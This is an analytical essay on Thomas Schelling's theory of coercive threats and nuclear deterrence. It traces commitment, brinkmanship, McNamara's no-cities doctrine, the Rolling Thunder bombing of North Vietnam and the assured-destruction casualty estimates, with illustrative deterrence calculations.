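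Unlike brute force, which succeeds when it is used, the power to hurt works best when withheld, because people yield to avoid pain that is still to come. Schelling illustrates this with a scene from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to make him say where the money is. The captive keeps quiet, and the mate laughs, because a man with a cut throat cannot tell them where it is.

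A successful threat of violence may leave little damage. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, but Schelling thought the threat of violence had made the Danes submit. In 1847 the American army captured Mexico City and, with little brutality, exchanged it for everything the United States wanted from the war. Withholding violence there worked partly because the Americans had already shown what they could do at Vera Cruz, which they had shelled into surrender while refusing to let its women and children leave.

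### What nuclear weapons changed

Schelling disagreed with the common view in the 1960s that what was new was humanity's power to destroy itself. By August 1945 Japan was defenceless, and the United States could probably have exterminated its population with ordinary bombing, blockade, invasion and disease. Against people who cannot defend themselves, he wrote, an ice pick would do. But the Americans had no reason to do this, and even with one, they would not have continued for months after their anger had passed.

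A nuclear war could be over in hours, before its leaders had slept, leaving no time for anger to cool or for negotiators to stop it. Schelling could therefore imagine the United States killing 200 million Russians in a war of his own day, though not 80 million Japanese in the Second World War. The Crusaders who sacked Jerusalem in 1099 also acted in haste, burning things they might have carried away if they had had time to think. Schelling did not think that nuclear war had to be fast, or that a slower war would necessarily be more sensible. If each side could drop only one bomb a day, the war might resemble a huge campaign of terror, with time to bargain between explosions. But the governments of the First World War had plenty of time to reconsider after the Battle of the Marne in 1914, and they fought for four more years.

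The order of events also changed. Persian, Greek and Roman armies massacred or enslaved whole populations, but only after they had won, and the losers could not do the same to them. In the First World War, the Germans could not bayonet French civilians by the million until they had broken through the Allied lines. Blockades and bombers reached civilians earlier, but in Europe they did not decide either world war. Germany's V-2 rocket could fly over any army, but the Germans had no warhead destructive enough to make it decisive. With nuclear missiles, a country can devastate an enemy it has not defeated, and military victory does not protect it from being devastated itself. Schelling saw this as the last of three stages in which European civilians went from bystanders to targets.

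Nuclear weapons let two countries hold each other's people hostage without either having won a war. Churchill had already suggested a similar idea in a 1934 speech that Schelling quotes, saying that if two powers could do each other equally hideous damage from the air and neither gained by it, probably neither would begin. He admitted that he could not prove this in theory. Both sides bombed cities in the Second World War, which counts against a simple version of the hostage account. Schelling's explanation is that conventional bombing could not do enough harm quickly enough to be decisive.

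He treats the atomic bombs dropped on Japan as the great exception. They had some military value, but in his view their enormous advantage was the pain and shock they caused and the promise of more. Nobody can coerce the dead, so the political target of the Hiroshima bomb was "the survivors in Tokyo." On this reading, every Japanese city still standing became a hostage.

Schelling offers this as an account of the bombs' purpose and effect, but he cites no evidence of how Japan's leaders reasoned. In the next chapter he writes that the surrender resulted as much from shifts of authority within the Japanese government as from changes of mind. Hiroshima is also an imperfect example of hurting an enemy before victory. American aircraft were within range only because the United States had already won a long military campaign, and Japan could not do the same to American cities.

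### Seven conditions for coercion

*The Diplomacy of Violence* and the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, contain seven conditions under which a threat of harm can work, though Schelling does not list them.

1. The adversary treasures something that the threatener can harm, and the threatener knows what it is. If John Marshal really did not care about his son, King Stephen had chosen the wrong hostage.
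2. The adversary understands the demand. In 1950 China tried to warn the United States that it would fight rather than let American forces occupy all of North Korea. The Americans either missed the message or did not believe it, and they kept advancing toward the Chinese border.
3. The harm depends on what the adversary does. A man who expects to die in any case has no reason to obey.
4. Compliance brings safety. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other man believes that he can stop and live. A government that expects to be attacked whatever it does has a reason to attack first.
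5. The threatener gains little from the harm itself. If he enjoyed the adversary's pain more than anything the adversary could do for him, he would simply inflict it. Obeying must also cost the adversary less than the harm would.
6. The adversary controls his own actions. A driver who risks a collision may frighten another driver into giving way, but the threat will not work on an unmanned vehicle.
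7. The means of harm survive. A gunfighter who dies before he can draw has no hold over the man who shot him.

In a reciprocal exchange of hostages each government is both threatener and adversary, so all seven conditions must hold in both directions.

Several of these conditions are harder to meet when the adversary is a government. Schelling warns against treating a state as one person who can change his mind. The people a threat frightens most may have no authority, and those in authority may have nothing to gain by yielding. He considered Hitler "uncoercible." Some of Hitler's generals could be moved by the harm Germany faced, but they lacked the organization and skill to remove him, and their plot failed. To coerce such a government, an enemy may have to change who governs.

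### The deterrence condition

Schelling gives no formula for deterrence, but the core of his argument fits a short inequality. A threat of retaliation deters an attack if

s × (w × H + L) > G

Here s is the chance of retaliation as the attacker judges it, H is the number of his own people who would die, L is everything else he would lose, and G is what he would gain by attacking. The valuation weight, w, is how much the deaths matter to him. If H is in millions, and G and L are in points on his own scale, then w is the number of points he would lose for each million dead. In the earlier example of the truce, the lord's son was worth 15 to him, and that single figure took the place of the whole expression in brackets.

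Take invented values of 100 for G, 50 for H and 20 for L. If the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance of retaliation, he expects to lose 0.5 × (50w + 20), or 25w + 10. This is more than 100 only if w is greater than 3.6. If he thinks the chance is 90%, w only has to be greater than about 1.8.

| Chance of retaliation (s) | Valuation weight (w) must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | about 1.8 |
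| 1 | 1.6 |

A leader who counts each million deaths as 2 points would hold back from the attack if the chance of retaliation were nine in ten, but not if it were even. With w below 1.6, even certain retaliation would not stop him. The other side could make up for a low w by threatening more people, since doubling H to 100 halves every figure in the right-hand column. But if w is zero, the number of people makes no difference, and only L can deter him. At even odds, L would have to be worth more than 200 points to him, so his enemy would have to threaten something he values that much, such as his army, his hold on power or his own life.

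The inequality assumes that the attacker is safe if he does nothing. Suppose instead that he sees a chance, a, of suffering the same devastation even if he keeps the peace. Since he runs that risk anyway, only the difference between the two chances can deter him, and the condition becomes

(s − a) × (w × H + L) > G

If the enemy sees a 90% chance of retaliation (s = 0.9) and a 40% chance of being attacked even if it holds back (a = 0.4), w must exceed 3.6 for deterrence to hold, just as it must when retaliation has an even chance and peace is perfectly safe. A government can therefore weaken its own deterrent by making its enemy expect an attack, even if its retaliatory force is as reliable as before.

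### Why anyone would carry out the threat

If the attacker is certain that his victims will not retaliate, then s is zero and the terms inside the brackets have no effect. Schelling himself recognized the difficulty Field raises, that rational victims would have no reason to retaliate. In *The Diplomacy of Violence* he remarks that killing a hundred million people in the Soviet Union would be useless in stopping a Soviet attack, especially if the killing came afterwards. He had written in *Strategy with a Random Ingredient*, part of his 1960 book, that the purpose of a threat is to deter beforehand, not to take revenge later.

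A government that does not want to retaliate could bluff. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, the philosopher Kavka thinks bluffing is generally promising when someone needs to make a threat he would rather not carry out. But it may fail if he is a poor liar, if the threat comes from a group that decides collectively, or if the adversary is shrewd and knows him well. The last two difficulties apply to a nuclear power, which must involve many people in its plans and which a rival government studies for years. Kavka notes that writers on strategy often say nuclear deterrence works only if the defender really intends to retaliate.

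Schelling's first answer is *commitment*, which means arranging matters in advance so that one cannot back down, or would lose a great deal by doing so. In *The Art of Commitment*, he points out that a threat may work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener just as badly, as long as the adversary believes it. Pedestrians, for example, stop trucks by stepping in front of them. In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks safely past the London police because they believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him.

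The chemist relies on his character, but Schelling did not think the American government could. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly "automatically." A government that must appear responsible in everything else cannot keep up such performances for long. But it can give up its means of retreat, as the Greek general and historian Xenophon did when he placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine so that the enemy would know they had to fight. A side that cannot retreat leaves its opponent with the last chance to avoid a fight. A Norwegian order of 1949 used the law in a similar way, telling officers to mobilize after an armed attack whether or not the government had ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false.

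A government can also stake its reputation. If the United States abandoned one place it had promised to defend, the Soviet government would have less reason to believe its other promises. Schelling joked that the ultimate reason to defend California was that nobody who had given it up could convince the Russians he would fight for Oregon.

These methods suit deterrence better than what Schelling called *compellence*, using a threat to make an adversary do something. A defender can deter an advance by laying mines and waiting as long as necessary, but to compel a retreat he usually has to start doing harm and set a deadline, and he must convince the adversary that he will stop once he gets what he wants. Lord Portal, a British air marshal, described one old solution in a lecture on bombing the villages of Arab tribesmen. The British warned villagers to leave before the bombing, and their terms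 for stopping included a fine and actual hostages. Schelling thought the hostages were partly meant to let the British enforce the terms later without bombing again.

Commitment answers Field best when the threat is to defend an ally. If the United States fails to defend Berlin, it will still have other promises to keep and a reputation to lose, while a country whose cities are already in ruins may have neither. Schelling treats the threat to fight for one's homeland as believable without special effort, but he gives little argument that the same is true of a threat to destroy the attacker's cities when doing so can no longer save one's own. A machine that retaliated automatically would make that threat believable, but a false alarm might set it off. The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine, according to *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023).

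But Schelling also thought that no government could guarantee its own restraint. On 22 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that a nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western hemisphere would require a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. Schelling considered this irrational as a policy and inconsistent with Kennedy's earlier statements, but not entirely unbelievable. He argued that even if Kennedy had promised a moderate response, a single missile might still have set off an all-out war. An attacker therefore cannot safely set s at zero, and Brodie's point about small chances of a huge loss applies.

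### Leaving something to chance

In his second answer, Schelling deliberately uses this uncertainty. A government that says it *may* retaliate usually weakens its threat, because the enemy can guess that the government will prefer not to when the time comes. The threat is more believable if the outcome is partly outside the government's control.

Schelling imagines a driver whose passenger, a hitchhiker, pulls a gun on him. The driver threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window, but the hitchhiker has no reason to believe him. If the driver presses the accelerator to the floor, however, they are both immediately in danger, and they stay in danger until the hitchhiker gives in or the driver loses his nerve. The driver is willing to risk a crash he would never choose to cause. This works only because the risk rises gradually. If the car were safe below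 sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, he would have no intermediate risk to use.

In its purest form, the threat would be a sealed box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if a certain number comes up. The owner tells the enemy the odds and shows him that nothing will stop the wheel until the enemy complies. Schelling compares a 1 per cent risk of disaster each week with steady weekly damage worth 1 per cent of the disaster. The cumulative risk is almost 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 41 per cent after a year, so both sides have good reason to end the crisis quickly.

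A small chance of war is enough to protect a small prize. With the values used above, a one-in-twenty chance of retaliation would deter an attack worth 100 only if w were greater than 39.6. If the prize is worth only 5, the same chance deters anyone whose w is greater than 1.6, the same threshold as for certain retaliation and a prize of 100. The threatener also runs a smaller risk, because he still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding all-out war if the enemy ignores him.

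Schelling thought that limited wars and crises raised the risk of general war whether or not anyone intended it. When a Soviet move raised tension, both sides put their forces on alert, and alert forces were more likely to start a war through a false alarm. He compared American troops in Europe to a series of trip wires: each one the enemy crossed raised the daily chance of general war. He described brinkmanship as going down a slope that gets steeper and more slippery while tied to an adversary who will fall too.

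Many people thought the Cuban crisis worked this way. Kennedy's naval blockade made it more likely that someone would fire. An American spy plane accidentally strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and there were several false warnings of missile attack. In the usual account, as Pauly and McDermott describe it, Khrushchev tolerated less of this risk than Kennedy did and gave way.

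Pauly and McDermott object that even when chance plays a part, someone still has to choose. A stray aircraft cannot start a nuclear war unless a leader decides to respond with nuclear weapons, and a rational leader would still refuse. The political scientist Robert Powell had concluded that this undermines Schelling's theory, because nothing is really left to chance if leaders can always keep a limited conflict limited and only an irrational one would do otherwise. Pauly and McDermott reply that an enemy cannot predict anger, fear or the desire for revenge, even in a leader who is usually sensible. They find three sources of risk: a leader's overreaction to accidents, imperfect self-control and imperfect control of other people.

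Their charge that Schelling left human beings out of his theory fits the roulette box better than the rest of his chapter. He lists panic, misunderstanding and misuse of authority among the ways a war might start, and he says that a decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room. Later theorists have kept the idea. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 article, models states that fight a conventional war over some asset, knowing that the war may escalate to a nuclear exchange by accident or inadvertence.

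Anger and confusion can make a threat more believable, but they also make the person who feels them harder to deter. Schelling imagines a country that has committed itself to all-out war over every minor offence, and says the policy would not be crazy if the Soviet leaders were sure to understand it and to stay in control of themselves. When each side holds the other's people hostage, a leader who seems a little out of control frightens his enemy, but he may also fail to respond sensibly to the threat against his own people.

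### The garrison in Berlin

West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, surrounded by Soviet forces. Its garrison of about 12,000 allied troops, 7,000 of them American, could not have held the city against a determined attack. Schelling asked what they could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." If they died fighting, the United States could hardly treat the loss of the city as a minor matter. He thought this prospect was enough to hold back the entire Soviet army.

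Schelling calls such a force a trip wire, not hostages. But the soldiers were hostages in the sense used here, because the United States valued them and the Soviet army could kill them at any time. The American government had itself put them in that position. It had used similar reasoning when it asked Congress for authority to station divisions in Europe. It argued that the troops were there to leave the Soviet Union in no doubt that an attack would involve the United States, not to defeat a superior Soviet army.

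The arrangement reverses the usual role of a hostage. When the Helvetii gave hostages to the Sequani, they expected the Sequani to harm the hostages if the Helvetii broke their word. The American soldiers in Berlin would die in the Soviet attack, before the United States had decided whether to keep its word, and their deaths would make it harder for the United States to break it. Schelling stresses that the soldiers represented the pride, honour and reputation of the American government, so even a president who cared little for them might feel bound to respond.

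Hostages of this kind can also bind an ally against its will. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island near the mainland. They could not easily have left under fire, so an attack would have forced him to fight for the island or lose them. The American government had little wish to fight for Quemoy, but it would probably have had to rescue him. By 1958 it regarded this commitment as an embarrassment it could not gracefully escape.

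Schelling wrote that the Soviets had not dared to cross into West Berlin, but it is unclear why they did not cross. He conceded in the same chapter that a country that gives in to a deterrent threat need never admit it, and that nobody can be sure NATO prevented a Soviet conquest of Western Europe. The Berlin Wall offers a somewhat better test. The West had a precise commitment to its own part of the city, where it had soldiers, but only a vague one to Berlin as a whole. When the Wall went up in 1961, the Western governments concluded that their obligations did not require them to use force against it, and Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected this. The comparison is still imperfect, because the Soviet side already controlled the ground the Wall stood on.

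## 1962 to 1972: sparing cities in war so that they can still be threatened

Schelling's trip wires were meant to prevent war. If war began anyway, most people in the early 1960s expected each side to destroy as much of the other as it could, including the cities it had been holding hostage. But an enemy can threaten a city only while it is standing, and once it is destroyed, its government has one less reason to restrain itself. A country at war might therefore spare the enemy's cities so that the threat of destroying them would continue to restrain the enemy, as it had in peacetime.

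On 16 June 1962, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara gave a speech to graduating students at the University of Michigan, later abridged as *The No-Cities Doctrine* (McNamara 1962). He proposed that if an enemy launched a major attack on NATO, the United States should aim to destroy the enemy's forces and not its civilian population. He said that even after a massive surprise attack, the alliance would have enough weapons left to destroy the enemy's society "if driven to it." He argued that holding these weapons back would give the enemy a very strong incentive to spare American cities. He thought missile submarines were well suited to this reserve because they were so hard to attack.

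Much of the speech was addressed to America's allies, some of whom wanted nuclear forces of their own. McNamara called small independent forces dangerous, expensive and unconvincing as a deterrent, and he wanted central control of the whole nuclear campaign. The hostage argument helps explain why. If France destroyed Moscow on its own, the Americans would lose the hostage they most wanted to keep, and the Soviet government might retaliate before finding out who had fired the missile.

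In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling calls the proposal a sensible way to think about war, but he rejects McNamara's claim that it resembled past conventional campaigns. In those campaigns, armies had to win before they could do much to the enemy's people. McNamara was proposing to spare people he could kill at once, on condition that the enemy did the same. Schelling compares this to the way even bitter enemies have often refrained from mutilating prisoners of war, since each side holds some of the other's.

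Schelling returns to the speech in *The Diplomacy of Ultimate Survival*, the fifth chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Isegoria's blog post *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic, noisy* (2026) gives long extracts from the chapter. Schelling separates two ideas that McNamara had joined. A country attacks the enemy's forces to stop them from destroying its own cities or forces, and it spares the enemy's cities so that it can still threaten them. It could do either without the other. In a passage that Anne-Marie Slaughter quotes in her introduction to the book's 2020 edition, he writes that living Russians, undamaged Russian cities and unfired American weapons might be among America's most valuable assets.

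Schelling found the same advice in Thucydides. In 432 BC, as Sparta considered war with Athens, King Archidamus urged his fellow Spartans to think of Athenian land "as though it was a hostage in your possession" and to spare it for as long as possible. Sparta went to war the next year with Archidamus in command. He lingered near the border, reportedly because he thought the Athenians might give in while their land was still untouched, but they used the delay to move their property inside the city walls.

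### Why a spared city can still deter

Suppose countries A and B are already at war, and B expects to gain 20 points by destroying A's cities. B has ten cities, worth 10 points each, and A will destroy either all those still standing or none. By the deterrence condition, B holds back if attacking would raise its expected losses by more than 20 points.

| Situation | B's cities still standing | Chance of losing them if B attacks A's | Chance of losing them if B holds back | Expected loss added by attacking | Does B hold back? |
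|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has spared them and kept a reserve | 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 70 | Yes |
| A has destroyed nine of them | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 7 | No |
| A has spared them, but B expects A to attack them soon | 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 10 | No |
| A has spared them but has few weapons left | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | No |

Besides sparing B's cities, A must keep the means to destroy them and persuade B that they will survive if B shows the same restraint. Persuading B is harder during a war than before one, because A is already firing nuclear weapons at B's territory.

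### The war in two stages

Schelling writes that discussions of counterforce targeting often assumed a war would have two stages. In the first, both sides would try to disarm each other while leaving cities alone. In the second, the side that came out ahead would dictate terms by threatening the other's cities.

Suppose A starts with 500 missiles and B with 300, and each missile has an even chance of destroying its target. A fires one missile at each of B's, which leaves A with 200 and B with about 150. B fires 100 of those at A's missiles and destroys about 50. A now has about 150 left and B has about 50. If 50 missiles are enough to destroy every large city in A, A's three-to-one advantage does not protect its people. The two sides have used 400 missiles and killed a great many people, and each still holds the other's cities hostage. Schelling calls such an exchange only an overture to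 the serious war.

A could keep firing at B's missiles. One more shot at each would leave about 25, and B, losing its ability to threaten A's cities, might use its missiles while it still had them. For Schelling, the right choice depends on what B would otherwise do. If B is certain to fire everything at civilians as fast as it can, A should attack B's weapons immediately. If B would prefer to pause and negotiate, but would fire its weapons rather than lose them, the attack would cause the destruction A wanted to prevent. A government in the middle of a war would probably have to guess which case it faced.

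Schelling doubted that the second stage would be simple either. People compared it to two cars speeding toward each other, where the driver with his whole family aboard gives way to the driver with only part of his. Schelling instead imagined a case in which he seizes his neighbour's children on their way home from school and the neighbour seizes Schelling's. Each man wants to protect his own children and perhaps also settle some other disputes. Schelling knew of no straightforward way to work out which children would get hurt or who would give in.

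According to Slaughter, the physicist Leo Szilard, who had encouraged the building of the atomic bomb, proposed that the United States publish a list of penalties for invading countries under its protection. For each invasion, the Soviet Union would lose a city of "appropriate size." It would probably destroy an equivalent American city in return, and Szilard thought that accepting this loss would prove American resolve. Slaughter reports that Schelling disagreed. Each exchange would destroy hostages on both sides, leaving both governments with less to lose in the next round.

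### What restraint would require

The side that spares cities needs its enemy to see what it has hit and what it has deliberately avoided, and to understand what it expects in return. Schelling admitted that a campaign against weapons would be noisy and its choice of targets somewhat ambiguous to the other side. Officers who have lost their radar and telephones may not be able to tell an attack on an airfield outside a city from an attack on the city.

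Coercion also requires that the enemy still have a government. Destroying the enemy's command posts might disorganize his attack, but it might also kill the only people who could order his forces to stop. Schelling called this a genuine dilemma that nobody could resolve without detailed knowledge of how the enemy controlled his weapons. He noted that victorious governments have usually wanted someone on the other side with the authority to surrender.

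Even two governments that both wanted to stop might not have time to arrange it. Missiles in protected shelters can be held back, but bombers in the air burn fuel and their crews get tired. If the bombers still have bases to land at, they may be easy targets once they are on the ground. Schelling thought the simplest arrangement, a cease-fire, had the best chance, perhaps without either side proposing it, if both prolonged a pause.

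A cease-fire that required one side to disarm would create another problem. A weaker country gains in bargaining if its enemy thinks it has hidden missiles, but once it accepts terms, it may have to prove that those missiles never existed. Schelling suggested that it might fire its remaining missiles at a place where the other side could watch them land, bring its submarines to the surface and let enemy reconnaissance aircraft fly over unopposed. The terms might even include handing over people as hostages, as in Caesar's time. He thought that governments would have to prepare for all this before the war, though he expected the negotiations to be improvised and disorderly anyway.

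### The objections and McNamara's retreat

Schelling reports that almost everyone attacked the speech. Peace campaigners accused McNamara of making nuclear war acceptable, and some military men accused him of making it look too mild to deter the Soviet Union. The French thought he had designed the doctrine to be incompatible with their nuclear force.

Some analysts objected that the strategy suited only the stronger side yet relied on the weaker side to cooperate. In the example above, B starts with fewer missiles and is sure to do badly if the two sides attack each other's forces, so its best means of influence is the threat to A's cities. Schelling partly answers this objection by separating sparing cities from attacking forces. B can decline to attack A's forces and still spare A's cities, because sparing them protects its own. But if A keeps destroying B's missiles, B has less and less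 time before its threat becomes worthless.

Soviet leaders tended to dismiss the idea of restraint in a nuclear war. Schelling thought this did them no harm in peacetime, since it let them ridicule American strategy and threaten massive retaliation, and he expected them to change their minds on the brink of war. He may have been right, but he was relying on a change of mind that nobody could observe until it was almost too late to matter. An American president would have had to spare Soviet cities without knowing whether it had happened.

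Attacks on military forces would still kill many civilians, because many air bases and naval ports are close to towns and explosions at ground level spread radioactive dust far downwind. McNamara himself said that everyone in the alliance would almost certainly suffer deeply in a major nuclear war. Heavy civilian losses would also weaken the hostage argument, because the more people the first stage killed, the less each side would have left to protect and the harder it would be for each side to recognize the other's restraint.

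The strongest objection came from Schelling's earlier work. McNamara spoke of attacking Soviet forces only after a Soviet attack, but this required the kind of weapons that Schelling had warned in 1960 give both sides an incentive to strike first. A doctrine meant to save cities during a war could therefore make war more likely.

McNamara soon stopped emphasizing the idea. According to the introduction to *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*, a 2011 reprint, the public feared that talk of limited war would make nuclear weapons easier to use. Cost also mattered, because the Air Force used the doctrine to justify asking for more missiles, and a country that means to destroy its enemy's forces needs more weapons whenever the enemy adds some. McNamara made assured destruction his public standard, although planning for less than all-out war continued.

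The new standard conflicted with the old idea. *Weakening the Belief in General War* (1967), a review of Schelling's book in the journal *World Politics*, quotes McNamara as wanting American forces to convince others of what a general nuclear war would "inevitably" bring about. That may be an excellent threat before a war, but an enemy who believes that his cities are doomed once war starts gains nothing by sparing anyone else's (the third case in the table). Schelling recognized the choice between making war as frightening as possible and keeping some chance of mutual restraint if it came.

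### Hanoi as a hostage

No two countries have ever tried to spare each other's cities in a nuclear war. The American bombing of North Vietnam tested a related idea at a much lower level of violence. North Vietnam was supporting the Viet Cong, communist insurgents fighting the government of South Vietnam, an American ally. The campaign, Rolling Thunder, lasted from 2 March 1965 to 1 November 1968, and estimates of the bombs used range from about 640,000 to 860,000 tons.

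Part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of American policy in Vietnam, became public in 1971. The papers describe a belief among leading officials that calculated doses of force would produce predictable responses. Some hoped that a "slow squeeze" would bring Hanoi to negotiate on American terms. *Key Texts From Pentagon's Vietnam Study*, a selection of the documents, includes a prediction that continued attacks would make North Vietnam's leaders consider whether to suspend their support for the Viet Cong or lose their major military facilities and industry.

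Some officials tried to make the punishment depend on North Vietnam's behaviour, as coercion requires. In *Excerpts from McGeorge Bundy's Memo to President Johnson, February 7, 1965*, Bundy (1965), the president's national security adviser, proposed matching reprisals to the level of violence in the South. He wanted Hanoi to know that the raids would ease if the violence did, and that the United States was not trying to destroy or conquer North Vietnam.

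On 20 April 1965 McNamara met Maxwell Taylor, the American ambassador to South Vietnam, and senior military commanders in Honolulu. As the Vietnam War Commemoration's *U.S. Leaders Agree to Expand the American Military Presence in Vietnam* records, they agreed to continue the air strikes and to increase American ground forces from about 33,000 to 82,000. The next day McNamara reported to the president that Taylor had expressed what seemed to be a shared view, that they should not "kill the hostage" by destroying what North Vietnam valued around Hanoi. But he also reported that they expected a settlement to come at least as much from Viet Cong failure in the South as from pain in the North.

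That summer McNamara argued in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that the pressure on North Vietnam came from "the credible threat of future destruction" rather than the current level of bombing. By then American aircraft had hit 3 of the 17 power plants on their list and had not touched the country's only iron and steel plant. But he also gave other reasons for avoiding the immediate surroundings of Hanoi and the port of Haiphong, where the targets had less direct military relevance and attacks risked a confrontation with the Soviet Union and China. Hanoi's leaders could easily have concluded that the Americans were sparing the city out of fear of its allies, and so would not have found the threat to destroy it later very believable.

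According to *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* in Military Strategy Magazine, Schelling advised John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, on the strategic direction of the Vietnam War, especially the 1965 bombing. The extent of his influence is unclear. Schelling later said that his theories had never directly influenced American Cold War policy, and in 1970 he stopped advising the government in protest at the expansion of the war into Cambodia.

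### What the bombing achieved

The fullest early assessment of the bombing is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a staff study by Robert Biles based on the Pentagon Papers. He reports a CIA estimate from early 1966 that the bombing had left about 80 per cent of North Vietnam's small modern industry and three-quarters of its population effectively insulated from air attack. North Vietnam kept fighting even though most of what the United States held hostage had survived.

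On 29 June 1966 the Americans began bombing North Vietnam's oil stores, which were among the targets they had been sparing. Within a month they had reportedly destroyed 70 per cent of the country's bulk storage capacity. But tankers unloaded onto barges offshore, the North Vietnamese dispersed fuel around the country in drums, and as many men and supplies as before continued to move south.

American officials had assumed that a poor country would treasure the few factories it had sacrificed so much to build. The Pentagon's historians later called the idea of coercing Hanoi by threatening those factories "a colossal misjudgment." Modern industry produced only about 12 per cent of North Vietnam's national income of $1.6 billion, or roughly $190 million a year, and the country's allies came to provide more than that in economic aid, about $340 million a year. In December 1967, a group of scientists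 working for the U.S. government concluded that total aid had been more than four times the damage from the bombing and that North Vietnam was a stronger military power than before.

Threatening people worked no better. By an official estimate, American air strikes killed about 52,000 civilians. North Vietnamese morale suffered, but not enough to change the government's policy, and the government used the bombing to mobilize people behind the war. State Department analysts had warned in 1965 that Hanoi might eventually feel it had little left to lose by fighting on, a reaction one would expect if the case for sparing cities is right. Of the five goals that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee study examined, the bombing achieved only one, making North Vietnam suffer heavily for fighting the war.

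Rolling Thunder is a poor test of whether withholding violence can work. The Americans were trying to make North Vietnam abandon a war it was already fighting, which is harder than deterring one, and its leaders thought time was on their side. The raids also gradually spread to most of the country, which left less of it to hold hostage. But the campaign counts against the belief that a government can change an enemy's choices by adjusting the pain it inflicts. The planners misjudged what the North Vietnamese leaders wanted from the war and what they were willing to lose for it.

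### From conventional bombs to nuclear threats

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape examined more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that hurting civilians with conventional bombs rarely makes a government give in. He argued that bombing succeeds when it persuades a government that its military strategy will fail, which he called denial. On his account, Rolling Thunder failed because guerrillas needed few supplies from the North. In 1972 North Vietnam attacked with tanks and heavy artillery, which needed a great deal of fuel and ammunition, and American bombing helped stop the offensive and bring about a settlement.

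Pape's conclusion depends on how he coded the campaigns, and critics have disputed his choices. Most campaigns hurt both civilians and armed forces, so he had to judge which kind of damage mattered. In December 1972 American B-52s bombed targets around Hanoi and Haiphong, and the two sides signed an agreement the following month. A historian who thinks those raids were decisive could code the case differently. One could also doubt that it was a success, since the agreement let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South. Pape likewise attributes Japan's surrender in 1945 mainly to its military position, whereas Schelling emphasized the shock of the atomic bombs. In 2001 Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested the theory statistically on a larger set of cases and also found that military vulnerability made success more likely and civilian vulnerability did not.

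Counting air campaigns also tends to miss the cases in which withheld violence worked best. If a government gives in to a threat before the first bomb falls, there is no campaign to count. The sample therefore contains many governments that had already shown they were hard to frighten.

Pape treated nuclear weapons as an exception because they can inflict more pain than any population could bear. Under the deterrence condition, if the prize is worth 100 points, punishment is certain and there are no other losses, a threat to kill 50 million people deters any leader who counts each million deaths as a loss of more than 2 points. A threat to kill 52,000, the estimated civilian toll in North Vietnam, deters only a leader who counts each million as a loss of more than about 1,900. The North Vietnamese leaders' refusal to yield to the smaller threat is therefore weak evidence of how they would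 have responded to the larger one.

North Vietnam's allies also could not have made up for the damage from a nuclear attack by sending fuel in drums. But a government making nuclear threats can misjudge what the enemy's leaders value, as the Americans did, and it would have far less time to discover its mistake. Rolling Thunder lasted more than three and a half years, long enough for several official studies to conclude that it was failing.

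## 1964 to 2026: how many people must be at risk, and whether they may be defended

McNamara's planners misjudged what North Vietnam's leaders were willing to lose. Planning for nuclear war required the same judgement about Soviet leaders. McNamara expressed it in his standard for the size of American nuclear forces, *assured destruction*, which was the ability to destroy a stated percentage of the Soviet population and industry even after absorbing a first strike.

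The U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a memorandum McNamara drafted for President Johnson in 1964, concedes that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would be enough. It assumes that losing about a quarter of its population, or 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of its industry would destroy the Soviet Union as a national society, and that any industrialized nation would find such destruction intolerable. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) gives McNamara's first standard as 25 to 30 per cent of the population and two-thirds of industry, and his later standard as 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry.

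### Where the percentages came from

The memorandum estimates the damage different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to Soviet cities. The last column below, calculated from its figures, shows how many people each additional warhead would kill.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per additional warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
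| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 37,500 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 22,500 |

Each additional warhead kills fewer people than the last because the planners targeted the biggest cities first. Beyond about 850 warheads, they were aiming at towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Industrial targets run out even sooner, so quadrupling the attack from 400 warheads to 1,600 destroys only another 6 per cent of industry.

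Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, published later estimates in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the book, they estimated that 100 warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. With 200 warheads, the shares rose to 21 and 72 per cent, and further warheads added much less.

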